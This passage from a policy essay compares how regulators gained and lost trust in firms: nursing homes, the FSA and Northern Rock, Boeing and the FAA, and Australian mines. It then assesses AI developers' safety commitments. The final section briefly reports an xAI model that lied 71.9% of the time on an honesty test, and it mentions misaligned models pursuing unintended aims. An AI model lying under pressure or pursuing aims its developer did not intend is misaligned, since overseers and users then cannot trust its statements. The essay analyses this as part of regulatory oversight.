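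The same home also shows how easily a firm can fake cooperation. Earlier enforcement had required it to put goals in residents' care plans, and it had chosen goals it could hardly fail to meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". Braithwaite and colleagues call this ritualism, which means following required procedures while losing sight of their purpose. A regulator that counted completed care plans would have rewarded the home for cooperating.

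### The compliance trap

The legal scholar Christine Parker identified a further difficulty in her work on how Australia enforced its cartel law. Regulators often face what researchers call a deterrence trap. Suppose a cartel earns a company 10 million and the regulator catches one cartel in ten. A fine would have to exceed 100 million to make the cartel unprofitable on average, which may be more than the company could pay or a court would impose. Responsive regulators try to overcome this by also telling executives that fixing prices is seriously wrong, using the threat of punishment to make them listen.

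Enforcement that carries a moral message works only if businesses and politicians broadly agree that the conduct is serious. Where they don't, executives find the message unfair or insulting, which can make them less willing to comply in the long run. Large companies may also lobby to weaken the regulator. The regulator can avoid that conflict by enforcing the law softly, but then it no longer deters anyone. Parker called this dilemma the compliance trap. It is a particular problem for the enforcement pyramid, because the regulator loses political support just when it needs to move up to harsher penalties.

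*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement*, a 2019 article, draws on other research about how people in regulated communities behave. It proposes that tit for tat is likely to succeed only if the regulator has the institutional capacity to bring the law and people's moral views closer together. This is a hypothesis, but it helps explain why the same sanction can improve one firm's conduct and provoke another. Everyone in Scholz's game agrees on what counts as evasion, but a real manager who thinks a rule is unreasonable will see a penalty as the regulator's failure to cooperate, and may retaliate.

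### Evidence from Australian nursing homes

The most detailed evidence on whether trust improves firms' compliance comes from nursing homes in Australia, where the federal government took over inspections in 1987. Teams of at least two inspectors, including a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. They rated it against 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety, then discussed the ratings with its staff. A home's compliance score was the number of standards it met. Inspectors visited 410 homes and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. When independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.96, unusually high for this kind of research.

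In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that nursing homes' compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. They recommended that regulators start with dialogue and trust and become more punitive if a home abused that trust.

The same study found that inspectors were more distrustful of homes at risk of slipping into poor care. Such a home might have deteriorated however the inspectors behaved, and its manager would have correctly remembered being distrusted. The association could therefore arise partly because inspectors are good at spotting trouble. It is still evidence that trust did not generally lead homes to relax, although a strict deterrence theory might predict that it would.

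Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, tested whether nursing homes improved more when their directors thought the inspection process was fair. They measured six aspects of fairness, including impartiality, consistency and respect for rights, and adjusted for each home's score at the first inspection. Only control, meaning that directors felt inspectors had listened to them and given them a chance to influence the result, had a statistically significant association with improvement. This is mixed support for the idea that fairness matters, although having a say is close to what principles-based regulation offers firms.

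The timing of the survey weakens even this result, because the researchers asked directors about control after the second inspection report was complete. A director who had just received a good report may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners, so the improved score may have caused the feeling of control. The questionnaire also went only to the 238 directors who had stayed in their jobs between inspections, and 83% of them replied.

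Inspectors' attitudes also seemed to matter. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) compared inspection teams by how they treated homes that fell short. Compliance improved after visits by teams that firmly disapproved of failures but treated the staff with respect. It fell by about the same amount after visits by teams that stigmatised the homes. Homes visited by tolerant and understanding teams came in between. Respectful disapproval had a stronger effect where the home and the inspectors depended on each other, and no effect where they had no connection. That fits the repeated game fairly well, since a firm has less reason to care about the opinion of an inspector it will never deal with again.

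The homes also provide a test of whether fear of punishment improves compliance. In interviews with 410 directors, Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found some evidence that homes complied better if their directors thought inspectors would detect failures. How likely or severe the directors expected sanctions to be made no difference. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, followed homes over time and again found partial support for the effect of expected detection. Detection also makes cooperation possible in the game, but there the size of the penalty should matter too, and in these homes it apparently did not.

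Resentment may be one reason for that. The head of an American nursing home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that a home fined unfairly would take the money from its food budget, cutting the meat and eggs, and blame the bureaucrats. Unlike an individual, an organisation that resents a fine can pass the cost on to the people the regulator is trying to protect.

All these results come from the same group of homes, which were mostly small organisations with one influential director. A large bank or a frontier developer has many more people between the inspector and the people who make decisions. Braithwaite and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run randomised trials, which could have assigned homes by chance to more trusting or more sceptical inspectors. Without such trials, the nursing home research does not show how much of the improvement was due to trust.

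### Experiments on trust and power

Tax researchers have come closer to separating cause from correlation. In 2019 Larissa Batrancea, Erich Kirchler and colleagues published an experiment in which 14,509 people in 44 countries imagined paying tax in an invented country. The researchers varied whether the country's tax authority was described as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and as powerful or weak. Both trust and power increased how much tax people intended to pay. Trust had the larger effect on voluntary compliance, and power had the larger effect on compliance that people felt forced into. Each had less effect when the other was high.

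Because the researchers controlled the descriptions, the differences in people's intentions must have come from trust and power, not from earlier history between taxpayers and the authority. That is an advantage over the nursing home studies. But the participants were individuals saying what they would do in an imaginary country, and most had no money at stake. A company's managers must consider shareholders, lawyers and competitors, and may behave quite differently when evasion is profitable.

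Surveys can reach real firms, but they again leave the cause unclear. The European research project TiGRE, for example, surveyed people in regulatory agencies, companies and other organisations across finance, food safety and data protection. Such a survey can show whether firms that trust their regulator also report better relations with it, but it cannot establish which came first. A firm with a good record has usually had pleasant dealings with its regulator and so has more reason to trust it.

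## How lapses destroy trust and what restores it

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people usually come to trust slowly, and that a single mishap or mistake can destroy their trust instantly. He called this trust asymmetry. A regulator, for example, can spend years learning that a firm is reliable, then lose that confidence over one falsified record.

### Bad news and good news

Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 students 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was run. Some were favourable, such as that the plant kept good records, and some unfavourable, such as that inspectors had found its records to be poor. The students rated how much each statement would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Slovic reported only how many students chose the most extreme ratings, but Eiser and White (2006) reanalysed all the answers in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding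 how Trust is Built and Lost*. On a scale that ran to seven in each direction, unfavourable statements lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while favourable ones raised it by 3.07.

Some good news raised students' trust much more than other good news. A local board with authority to close the plant raised it most, and an on-site government inspector also ranked high. Five years without problems did less, and one year did less still. These students seem to have cared more about whether someone could check and stop the managers than about a clean record.

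But nuclear power was unpopular, so bad news may have had more effect because it confirmed what the students already believed. To test this, White and Eiser told people about the same twelve events, set either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had more effect than good news for nuclear power, but good news had more effect for pharmaceuticals.

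*Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found much the same in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear opinions interpreted events to fit them, but among people with intermediate views, bad news still had more effect than good. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Real disasters may also change fewer minds than one would expect. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. When they surveyed the same people again afterwards, opinion had moved only modestly against nuclear power.

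Prior attitudes therefore explain much of Slovic's result but probably not all of it. In an experiment reported in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) asked 1,973 people in China how much they trusted most people in society. Some had first read about a street seller who changed his frying oil every day, and others about a restaurant manager who broke the rules by reusing old oil. Compared with people who read neither story, trust was 0.23 standard deviations higher among those who read about the seller and 0.43 lower among those who read about the manager. The experiment measured trust in strangers, which may behave differently from an inspector's trust in a company.

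White and Eiser also separated single events, such as an accident, from general policies, such as careful training of staff. The table gives the average size of the change in trust in the nuclear plant's managers, whether trust rose or fell.

| News about the plant | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data (scale to 7): single events | 5.10 | 2.50 |
| Slovic's data (scale to 7): policies | 4.35 | 3.64 |
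| New experiment (scale to 3): single events | 1.55 | 0.83 |
| New experiment (scale to 3): policies | 1.68 | 1.69 |

In the new experiment, a good policy raised trust as much as a bad one lowered it. Eiser and White concluded that policymakers who want to be trusted should describe policies that constrain their future behaviour, rather than publicise particular successes. But the participants read about these policies as established facts, whereas a regulator that receives a firm's new policy still has to find out whether the firm follows it.

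### Why recovery can take so long

Even an unbiased observer should often react more strongly to bad news about a firm than to good news. A year without a scandal is only weak evidence that a firm is trustworthy, since untrustworthy firms also get through most years without one. A falsified record is strong evidence that a firm is untrustworthy because trustworthy firms rarely falsify records.

Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that a firm is trustworthy. Suppose also that a trustworthy firm falsifies a record in 1% of years, an untrustworthy one does so in 20%, and inspectors always find out. One falsified record then reduces the regulator's confidence to 31%. Each clean year afterwards multiplies the odds that the firm is trustworthy by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so it takes about 14 clean years to get back to 90%.

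If inspectors find only a quarter of falsified records, a discovery damages trust just as much, but recovery takes about 61 years, because a year without a discovery may only mean that inspectors missed the falsification. A firm that wants to regain trust therefore has an interest in thorough inspection. The calculation also assumes that the firm never changes. If the firm replaces the people responsible, and the regulator believes they were the problem, the regulator has some reason to start again from a higher level of trust.

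### The Financial Services Authority and Northern Rock

Black recounts four reasons the FSA gave in 2007 for relying more on principles. Detailed rules had failed to stop firms selling people unsuitable products. Principles would last longer in a changing market, and senior managers and small firms would find them easier to understand. Long rulebooks also led firms to focus on the letter of the rules rather than their purpose. Politicians also had a commercial reason, because they were using the approach to attract business from New York to London.

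The FSA mostly left it to the large banks' managers to judge whether their business models were sound. Its supervisors checked that a bank had proper reporting lines and procedures. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north-east of England, had a risky strategy. It relied on financial markets for much of the money it lent, so it needed investors to keep buying its mortgages and renewing their loans to it.

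The FSA was supposed to monitor Northern Rock on a "close and continuous" basis, but Black writes that it did so remotely and ad hoc, while the rest of the FSA assumed that supervisors were doing far more than they were. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* records that about eighteen months before the bank's collapse, an FSA panel decided that it merited the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major risk reviews from two years to three. In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to calculate its capital needs with its own risk models, and the bank then raised its dividend.

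Markets froze in August 2007. In September the Bank of England had to lend to Northern Rock, and customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008. The FSA's internal auditors found that the supervisory team had not paid enough attention to the bank's business model as conditions worsened. Key meetings had also gone unrecorded, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*.

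Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that the supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard, though he thought it impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (quoted in Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*). In effect, the board blamed the way its staff had carried out the approach.

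That position lasted only until the wider banking collapse of autumn 2008, when the government had to rescue much larger banks. In March 2009 Sants announced "intensive supervision", in which officials would judge whether a bank's decisions were likely to end badly and, if so, intervene before they did. He said that "people should be very frightened of the FSA". He was hiring 280 more specialists and supervisors, an increase of 30%, according to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009).

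The FSA stopped deferring to managers' business judgment. It also reorganised so that a key supervision meeting could not go ahead without someone from its risk division, which had to approve every supervisory plan. Its fines rose by 53% in 2009–10, and a new policy allowed fines of up to 20% of a firm's revenue from the business concerned, or 40% of an individual's pay.

The principles stayed in the rulebook. The FSA had been using them more aggressively before the reversal, and the share of its enforcement actions based on principles alone rose from 30% in 2006–07 to 44% in 2007–08. But firms now had less assurance about how officials would apply them. *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants* reports that under Sants's new model the FSA would judge firms on "the outcomes and consequences of their actions", which offers little reassurance to firms that fear being judged in hindsight.

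Like Ford, Black thought that detailed rules "did not fare much better" than principles in the crisis. She called the crisis a global experiment in regulatory techniques, in which every technique failed at least once. She suggested that the FSA had arguably not been principles-based enough. It had never applied the close supervision it used for Treating Customers Fairly to the big banks' strategies, partly because London was competing with other financial centres for the banks' business but not for ordinary savers.

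Black concluded in 2010 that the trust central to principles-based regulation had gone, and that this could be fatal to the approach in practice. That trust does not seem to have returned. In one of his last speeches at the FSA, which City AM's *Sants* reports, Sants said that a regulator should work with firms in "constructive tension" and not in partnership. But regulators kept their principles, and the FCA added a new one in 2023 with its Consumer Duty. Since 2016 British regulators have been able to hold named senior managers at banks responsible for failures in their areas. Firms kept much of their freedom to interpret principles, but regulators became less willing to trust firms' own accounts of how they used that freedom.

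### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its work. In 2009 it gave Boeing a broad authorisation of this kind. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 staff. They helped to certify new designs and issued airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly.

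The arrangement used knowledge the FAA could hardly have duplicated. It also put those employees in an awkward position, because Boeing paid them and decided their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Boeing was then completing the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling airliner. The company had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres but later extended it to low speeds and made it more powerful. The final version could act on a reading from a single sensor.

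Boeing had a strong financial reason to present the aircraft as little different from the previous model. If pilots needed extra simulator training, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Those officials did not learn that MCAS could operate at low speeds, so they left MCAS out of their report, and airlines' manuals and training did not cover it. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

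Boeing's test results also did not reach the FAA. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

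Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than most other regulators. In November 2019, it took over from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, after Boeing found manufacturing defects.

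This was an odd match for the original lapse, because Boeing had withheld information about a design and the FAA responded by taking back the task of checking individual aircraft as they left the factory. The FAA could do those checks with a modest number of inspectors, but it lacked the expertise to take over Boeing's design work. Congress addressed design in a December 2020 law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and let the FAA approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The law also required the FAA to review assumptions about how pilots would react before delegating decisions on critical systems.

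The 737 MAX began returning to service in November 2020, after being grounded for twenty months. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once. The FAA had reviewed and flight-tested the changes, but it still kept control of the certificates.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and not replaced the four bolts that held it, and Boeing had no record of the removal. The FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors. According to the *New York Times*, Boeing failed 33 of the 89 checks in the FAA's production audit. The FAA then required an improvement plan and tracked Boeing's progress with agreed measures, such as hours of rework and parts shortages.

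On 29 September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAXs and 787s, with Boeing and the FAA to alternate weeks. The FAA said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality and could now move inspectors from final paperwork to earlier stages of assembly, where defects begin. In October it raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 a month.

The FAA restored this authority even though Boeing's record was still not clean. Two weeks earlier, it had proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who was acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Boeing's staff had described almost exactly this pressure in 2016. But by the FAA's account the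 colleague had judged the aircraft correctly, which is some evidence that Boeing's own people could do the job when managers did not interfere.

### Australian mines after the Gretley disaster

Firms can also stop trusting regulators, and they usually show it by keeping quiet. In November 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery in New South Wales broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. Until then the state's mines inspectors had relied on advice and persuasion, and none of the 33 deaths in the state's coal mines over the previous seven years had led to a prosecution.

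After an inquiry called for prosecutions, the state charged both companies that had operated the mine and several individuals. The defendants argued that they had relied on plans of the old workings from the government's mines department. The court held that they should have checked the plans themselves. It convicted the companies, two managers and a surveyor, although an appeal court overturned the surveyor's conviction. The state also set up an investigations unit staffed mainly by former police officers. Between 1999 and August 2008 it won 33 prosecutions, mostly over deaths and serious injuries.

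In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) investigated the effects through 151 interviews at 13 mines, and also spoke to company executives, inspectors and union officials. Managers thought the state might prosecute even careful people after an accident. One said investigators treated it as "almost automatic that somebody's guilty". In the repeated game described earlier, such false alarms remove a firm's reason to cooperate.

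Managers became guarded with inspectors and brought in lawyers at the start of accident investigations, which had been very unusual before Gretley. One inspector said managers refused to talk without a lawyer 10 to 20% of the time. Another said he could no longer find the root cause of some accidents. A mining company told a government review in 2005 that the industry waited more than two years to learn the lessons of fatal accidents, because the people involved said little until the prosecutions ended. Investigators had also begun looking into incidents in which nobody was seriously hurt, and a manager warned that this might stop people reporting them.

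Inspectors also grew more cautious, and many stopped giving advice because a company might use it as a defence in court. Some experienced managers and new graduates turned down posts that carried personal legal responsibility. Seymour (2009), in a paper for a mining safety conference, thought it arguable that the Gretley prosecutions had deterred competent mine surveyors.

Some of the mistrust had causes other than prosecutions. Companies said the department had informally agreed to let them use certain diesel equipment underground and then gone back on its word. Some regional inspectors had repeated managers' private remarks in official letters. Inspectors found basic breaches at mines that had recently passed their companies' internal audits, and one said he would not trust senior executives "as far as you could kick them".

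This is good evidence that candour declined, since inspectors and managers independently described the same change. There is much less evidence that mines became more dangerous. Gunningham and Sinclair found no credible statistics on the effect of mistrust, and there were too few deaths each year to reveal a trend. A coal industry research programme partly funded their work. The unions, which had pressed for prosecutions, wanted vigorous enforcement to continue.

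The earlier candour had also achieved less than managers fondly remember. In the 1980s, Gunningham found that inspectors routinely warned an asbestos mine before they visited, which let its managers hide many of the worst breaches. The miners had far more reason than companies to distrust such a regulator.

Some inspectors kept managers' trust even after Gretley. They offered advice, told managers in advance if they were looking at a serious breach, and used formal powers against those who would not cooperate. Engineering inspectors did particularly well. They held open meetings, usually quarterly, with representatives of each mine in their district, and attendance was reportedly 95 to 100%. Nobody took minutes, and participants could raise problems without fear of prosecution. Mistrust was greatest between inspectors and senior executives, who rarely dealt with each other directly.

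Gunningham and Sinclair recommended basing prosecutions on the risk a company had taken, its past record and how far it was to blame. A reckless mine would be prosecuted even if no one had been hurt, and a careful mine would not be prosecuted just because someone had. Legislators later addressed one of the industry's complaints by changing the burden of proof. From 2012, prosecutors had to prove that a company had failed to take reasonably practicable precautions, whereas previously the company had to prove that it could not have taken them.

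### What brought trust back

Only Boeing clearly regained a power that its regulator had withdrawn, and it did so through performance that the FAA had checked. The FAA inspected the factory, tracked agreed measures and then let Boeing certify some aircraft in alternate weeks. Because the FAA certified them in the other weeks, it could compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff. It could also take the authority back quickly if Boeing's standards slipped. In Slovic's experiment, too, the most reassuring news was that someone outside the company had the power to close the plant.

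Nearly six years passed before this partial return, but time alone did little to restore trust. Between late 2020 and the end of 2023, the 737 MAX flew without another fatal crash, while quality problems in the factory went uncorrected. The FAA learned little from that record about whether workers were recording repairs and replacing bolts, and much more from its 2024 audit.

Changing the people in charge had mixed results. Boeing dismissed its chief executive in December 2019 and replaced him with a ten-year member of its board, and the panel blew out under his leadership. An outsider took over in August 2024, and the FAA restored some authority about a year later. But the FAA had also increased its inspections, so nobody can tell how much the new leadership contributed. In New South Wales, new staff made matters worse, because former police officers replaced people whom managers knew. Replacing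 staff makes most sense when they caused the lapse, but it can destroy trust that depends on long acquaintance.

Disclosure helped most when it came early and people could speak safely, as in the engineering inspectors' meetings. Boeing's admissions in 2021 were useful to the public and to Congress, but they came more than two years after the first crash and as part of a deal to avoid prosecution. A regulator learns more about a firm's candour when the firm discloses a problem the regulator did not already know about.

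Apologies and new pledges achieved little by themselves. Boeing's chief executive apologised repeatedly in 2019, but the FAA still took over issuing the certificates that November. Boeing promised in its 2021 settlement to strengthen its programme for preventing and detecting fraud, and in May 2024 the Justice Department found that it had broken that promise. In New South Wales, mining companies lost further trust in the mining department when they believed it had broken its informal assurances. A regulator or firm that is unsure it can keep a new promise may therefore do better not to make one.

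## Whether AI developers have kept their safety commitments

Since 2023 frontier developers have made many promises about safety, most of them before any law required it. A regulator deciding how far to trust a developer can look at its record on those promises. A breach, in which a developer departs from a commitment still in force, is direct evidence that its promises are unreliable. A revision, in which the developer changes the commitment itself, can be honest and even sensible, but it suggests that the developer's other promises may change too, especially if it comes just as the old promise was about to become burdensome. Many promises are also too vague for anyone to show a breach, and keeping them gives a regulator no reason to trust the developer.

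### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed, for example, to let testers inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, and to publish reports on each model's abilities and limits. They also agreed to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model.

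Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They scored all 16 companies, giving a point for each indicator that a company's own publications showed it had met. They did not count leaks, press reports, other people's research or anything published after 2024.

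OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (about four points). The average was 53%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

A company could score low without breaching its commitments, because only one of the eight required companies to publish anything. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero. But a company with excellent security has good reason to keep quiet about it, and some of the eleven that scored zero hardly develop models of their own. High scores are also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a company acted because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway.

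Much of the text was too vague to test. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and another is whether it takes steps to protect children. The commitments were also narrower than they looked. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies also said only that they "intend" to keep the commitments until regulations cover substantially the same issues. California and New York now regulate some of those issues, so a company could argue that part of what it promised has lapsed.

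The study is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what would count as fulfilment and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

### Frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made a more testable promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

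The largest developers met the deadline. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with similar ones, which Anthropic (2026) counts among its policy's successes. These three had therefore already done most of what they promised. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had to produce new documents and did so in time. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites a count of 12 developers that published or updated frameworks during 2025.

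Other signatories broke the promise. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and replaced it with a fuller version six months late. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in June 2026. The institute was still urging Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, which counts against their safety practices, but they didn't break the pledge because they never signed it.

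### Releases that tested the frameworks

Publishing a safety framework is much easier for a developer than following it when a new model is ready to sell. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, describes several releases in which a developer's framework conflicted with its interest in selling the model.

xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts by itself, as coding models often do. On Gallagher's description of the threshold, this was a breach, and the clearest one among the large American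 developers. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit.

Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how its safety framework is read. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" in cybersecurity capability. The framework appeared to require that models with this rating have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

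Either they are right and OpenAI breached its framework, or OpenAI is right and the framework was too ambiguous to bind it on this point. Neither conclusion supports trusting OpenAI to interpret a principle. A bank unsure what "prudently" requires can ask its supervisor before it lends, but OpenAI decided for itself what its promise meant, when one of the two readings would have delayed a product.

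Google's case is harder to judge from outside. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the earlier evaluations applied. Google later said it had run additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published a report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had run on that model from the start.

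Google may have kept its commitment if it ran the additional evaluations, because the passage Gallagher quotes requires testing and does not mention publication. So this is not an established breach. But a supervisor who got those two answers in succession would reasonably want to see the test results.

### A threshold that Anthropic acted on

The best example of a developer keeping a burdensome promise is from Anthropic in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's newest models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It applied the safeguards anyway, including software that screens what users ask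 and what the model answers.

Here a developer was in doubt and chose the more cautious option even though it was less convenient, as a regulator would hope. The example is less impressive because, in the same month, Anthropic eased one of the security requirements that went with ASL-3 just as they were about to apply. The company no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders among its own staff. It announced the revision and gave a plausible reason, that terrorists were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it.

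### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy provided for pauses in training as well as safeguards. In 2023, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its precautions (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic still described the version in force from May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The commitment did not depend on what competitors did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also interprets the original policy as a commitment to pause.

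On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. In the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standard, a strong argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe, is now mostly a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following it unilaterally. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

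- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make the strong argument, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the strong argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some rivals are careless. An outsider would also struggle to show that Anthropic had broken either promise, because the company itself judges whether the evidence is clear and the lead is significant.

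Anthropic added other commitments that are easier to check. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it went ahead with them. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, outside reviewers must assess it publicly. About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed its procedures. If the company justifies a decision largely by arguing that competitors' models already impose similar risks, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the decision. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

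#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It said its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did not persuade governments or rivals to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had reported that security against the most capable states was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have made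 compliance easy by defining its future safety levels loosely, but thought it more honest to change the policy openly.

Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. A developer has a reason to prefer reassuring test results if its own promise penalises it for alarming ones. Dropping the promise may therefore make Anthropic's reports more candid. By the same reasoning, regulators should have been more sceptical of test results from the years when the promise was in force, and should be sceptical now of any developer with a similar rule.

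#### The critics' reply

Many critics called the change a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some observers now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. In a second post, he wrote that people had relied on the old promises in important decisions. An Anthropic insider replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the insider conceded that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a firmer commitment.

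Strictly, Anthropic revised its commitment rather than breaking it. The company announced and explained the change and, by its own account, made it before the old text required a pause. The change is therefore weak evidence that the company is dishonest, but much stronger evidence about how reliable voluntary promises are under competition. A commitment to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and it was predictable that rivals would keep going. A government that had relied on Anthropic to stop in those circumstances would have lost that assurance before needing it.

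The Seoul pledge makes this worse, because Anthropic and the other signatories told governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and the pledge made no exception for competition. A company cannot revise a promise to someone else the way it can rewrite its own policy. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has gone ahead with a model in circumstances that would breach the pledge, but it now openly reserves the right to do so.

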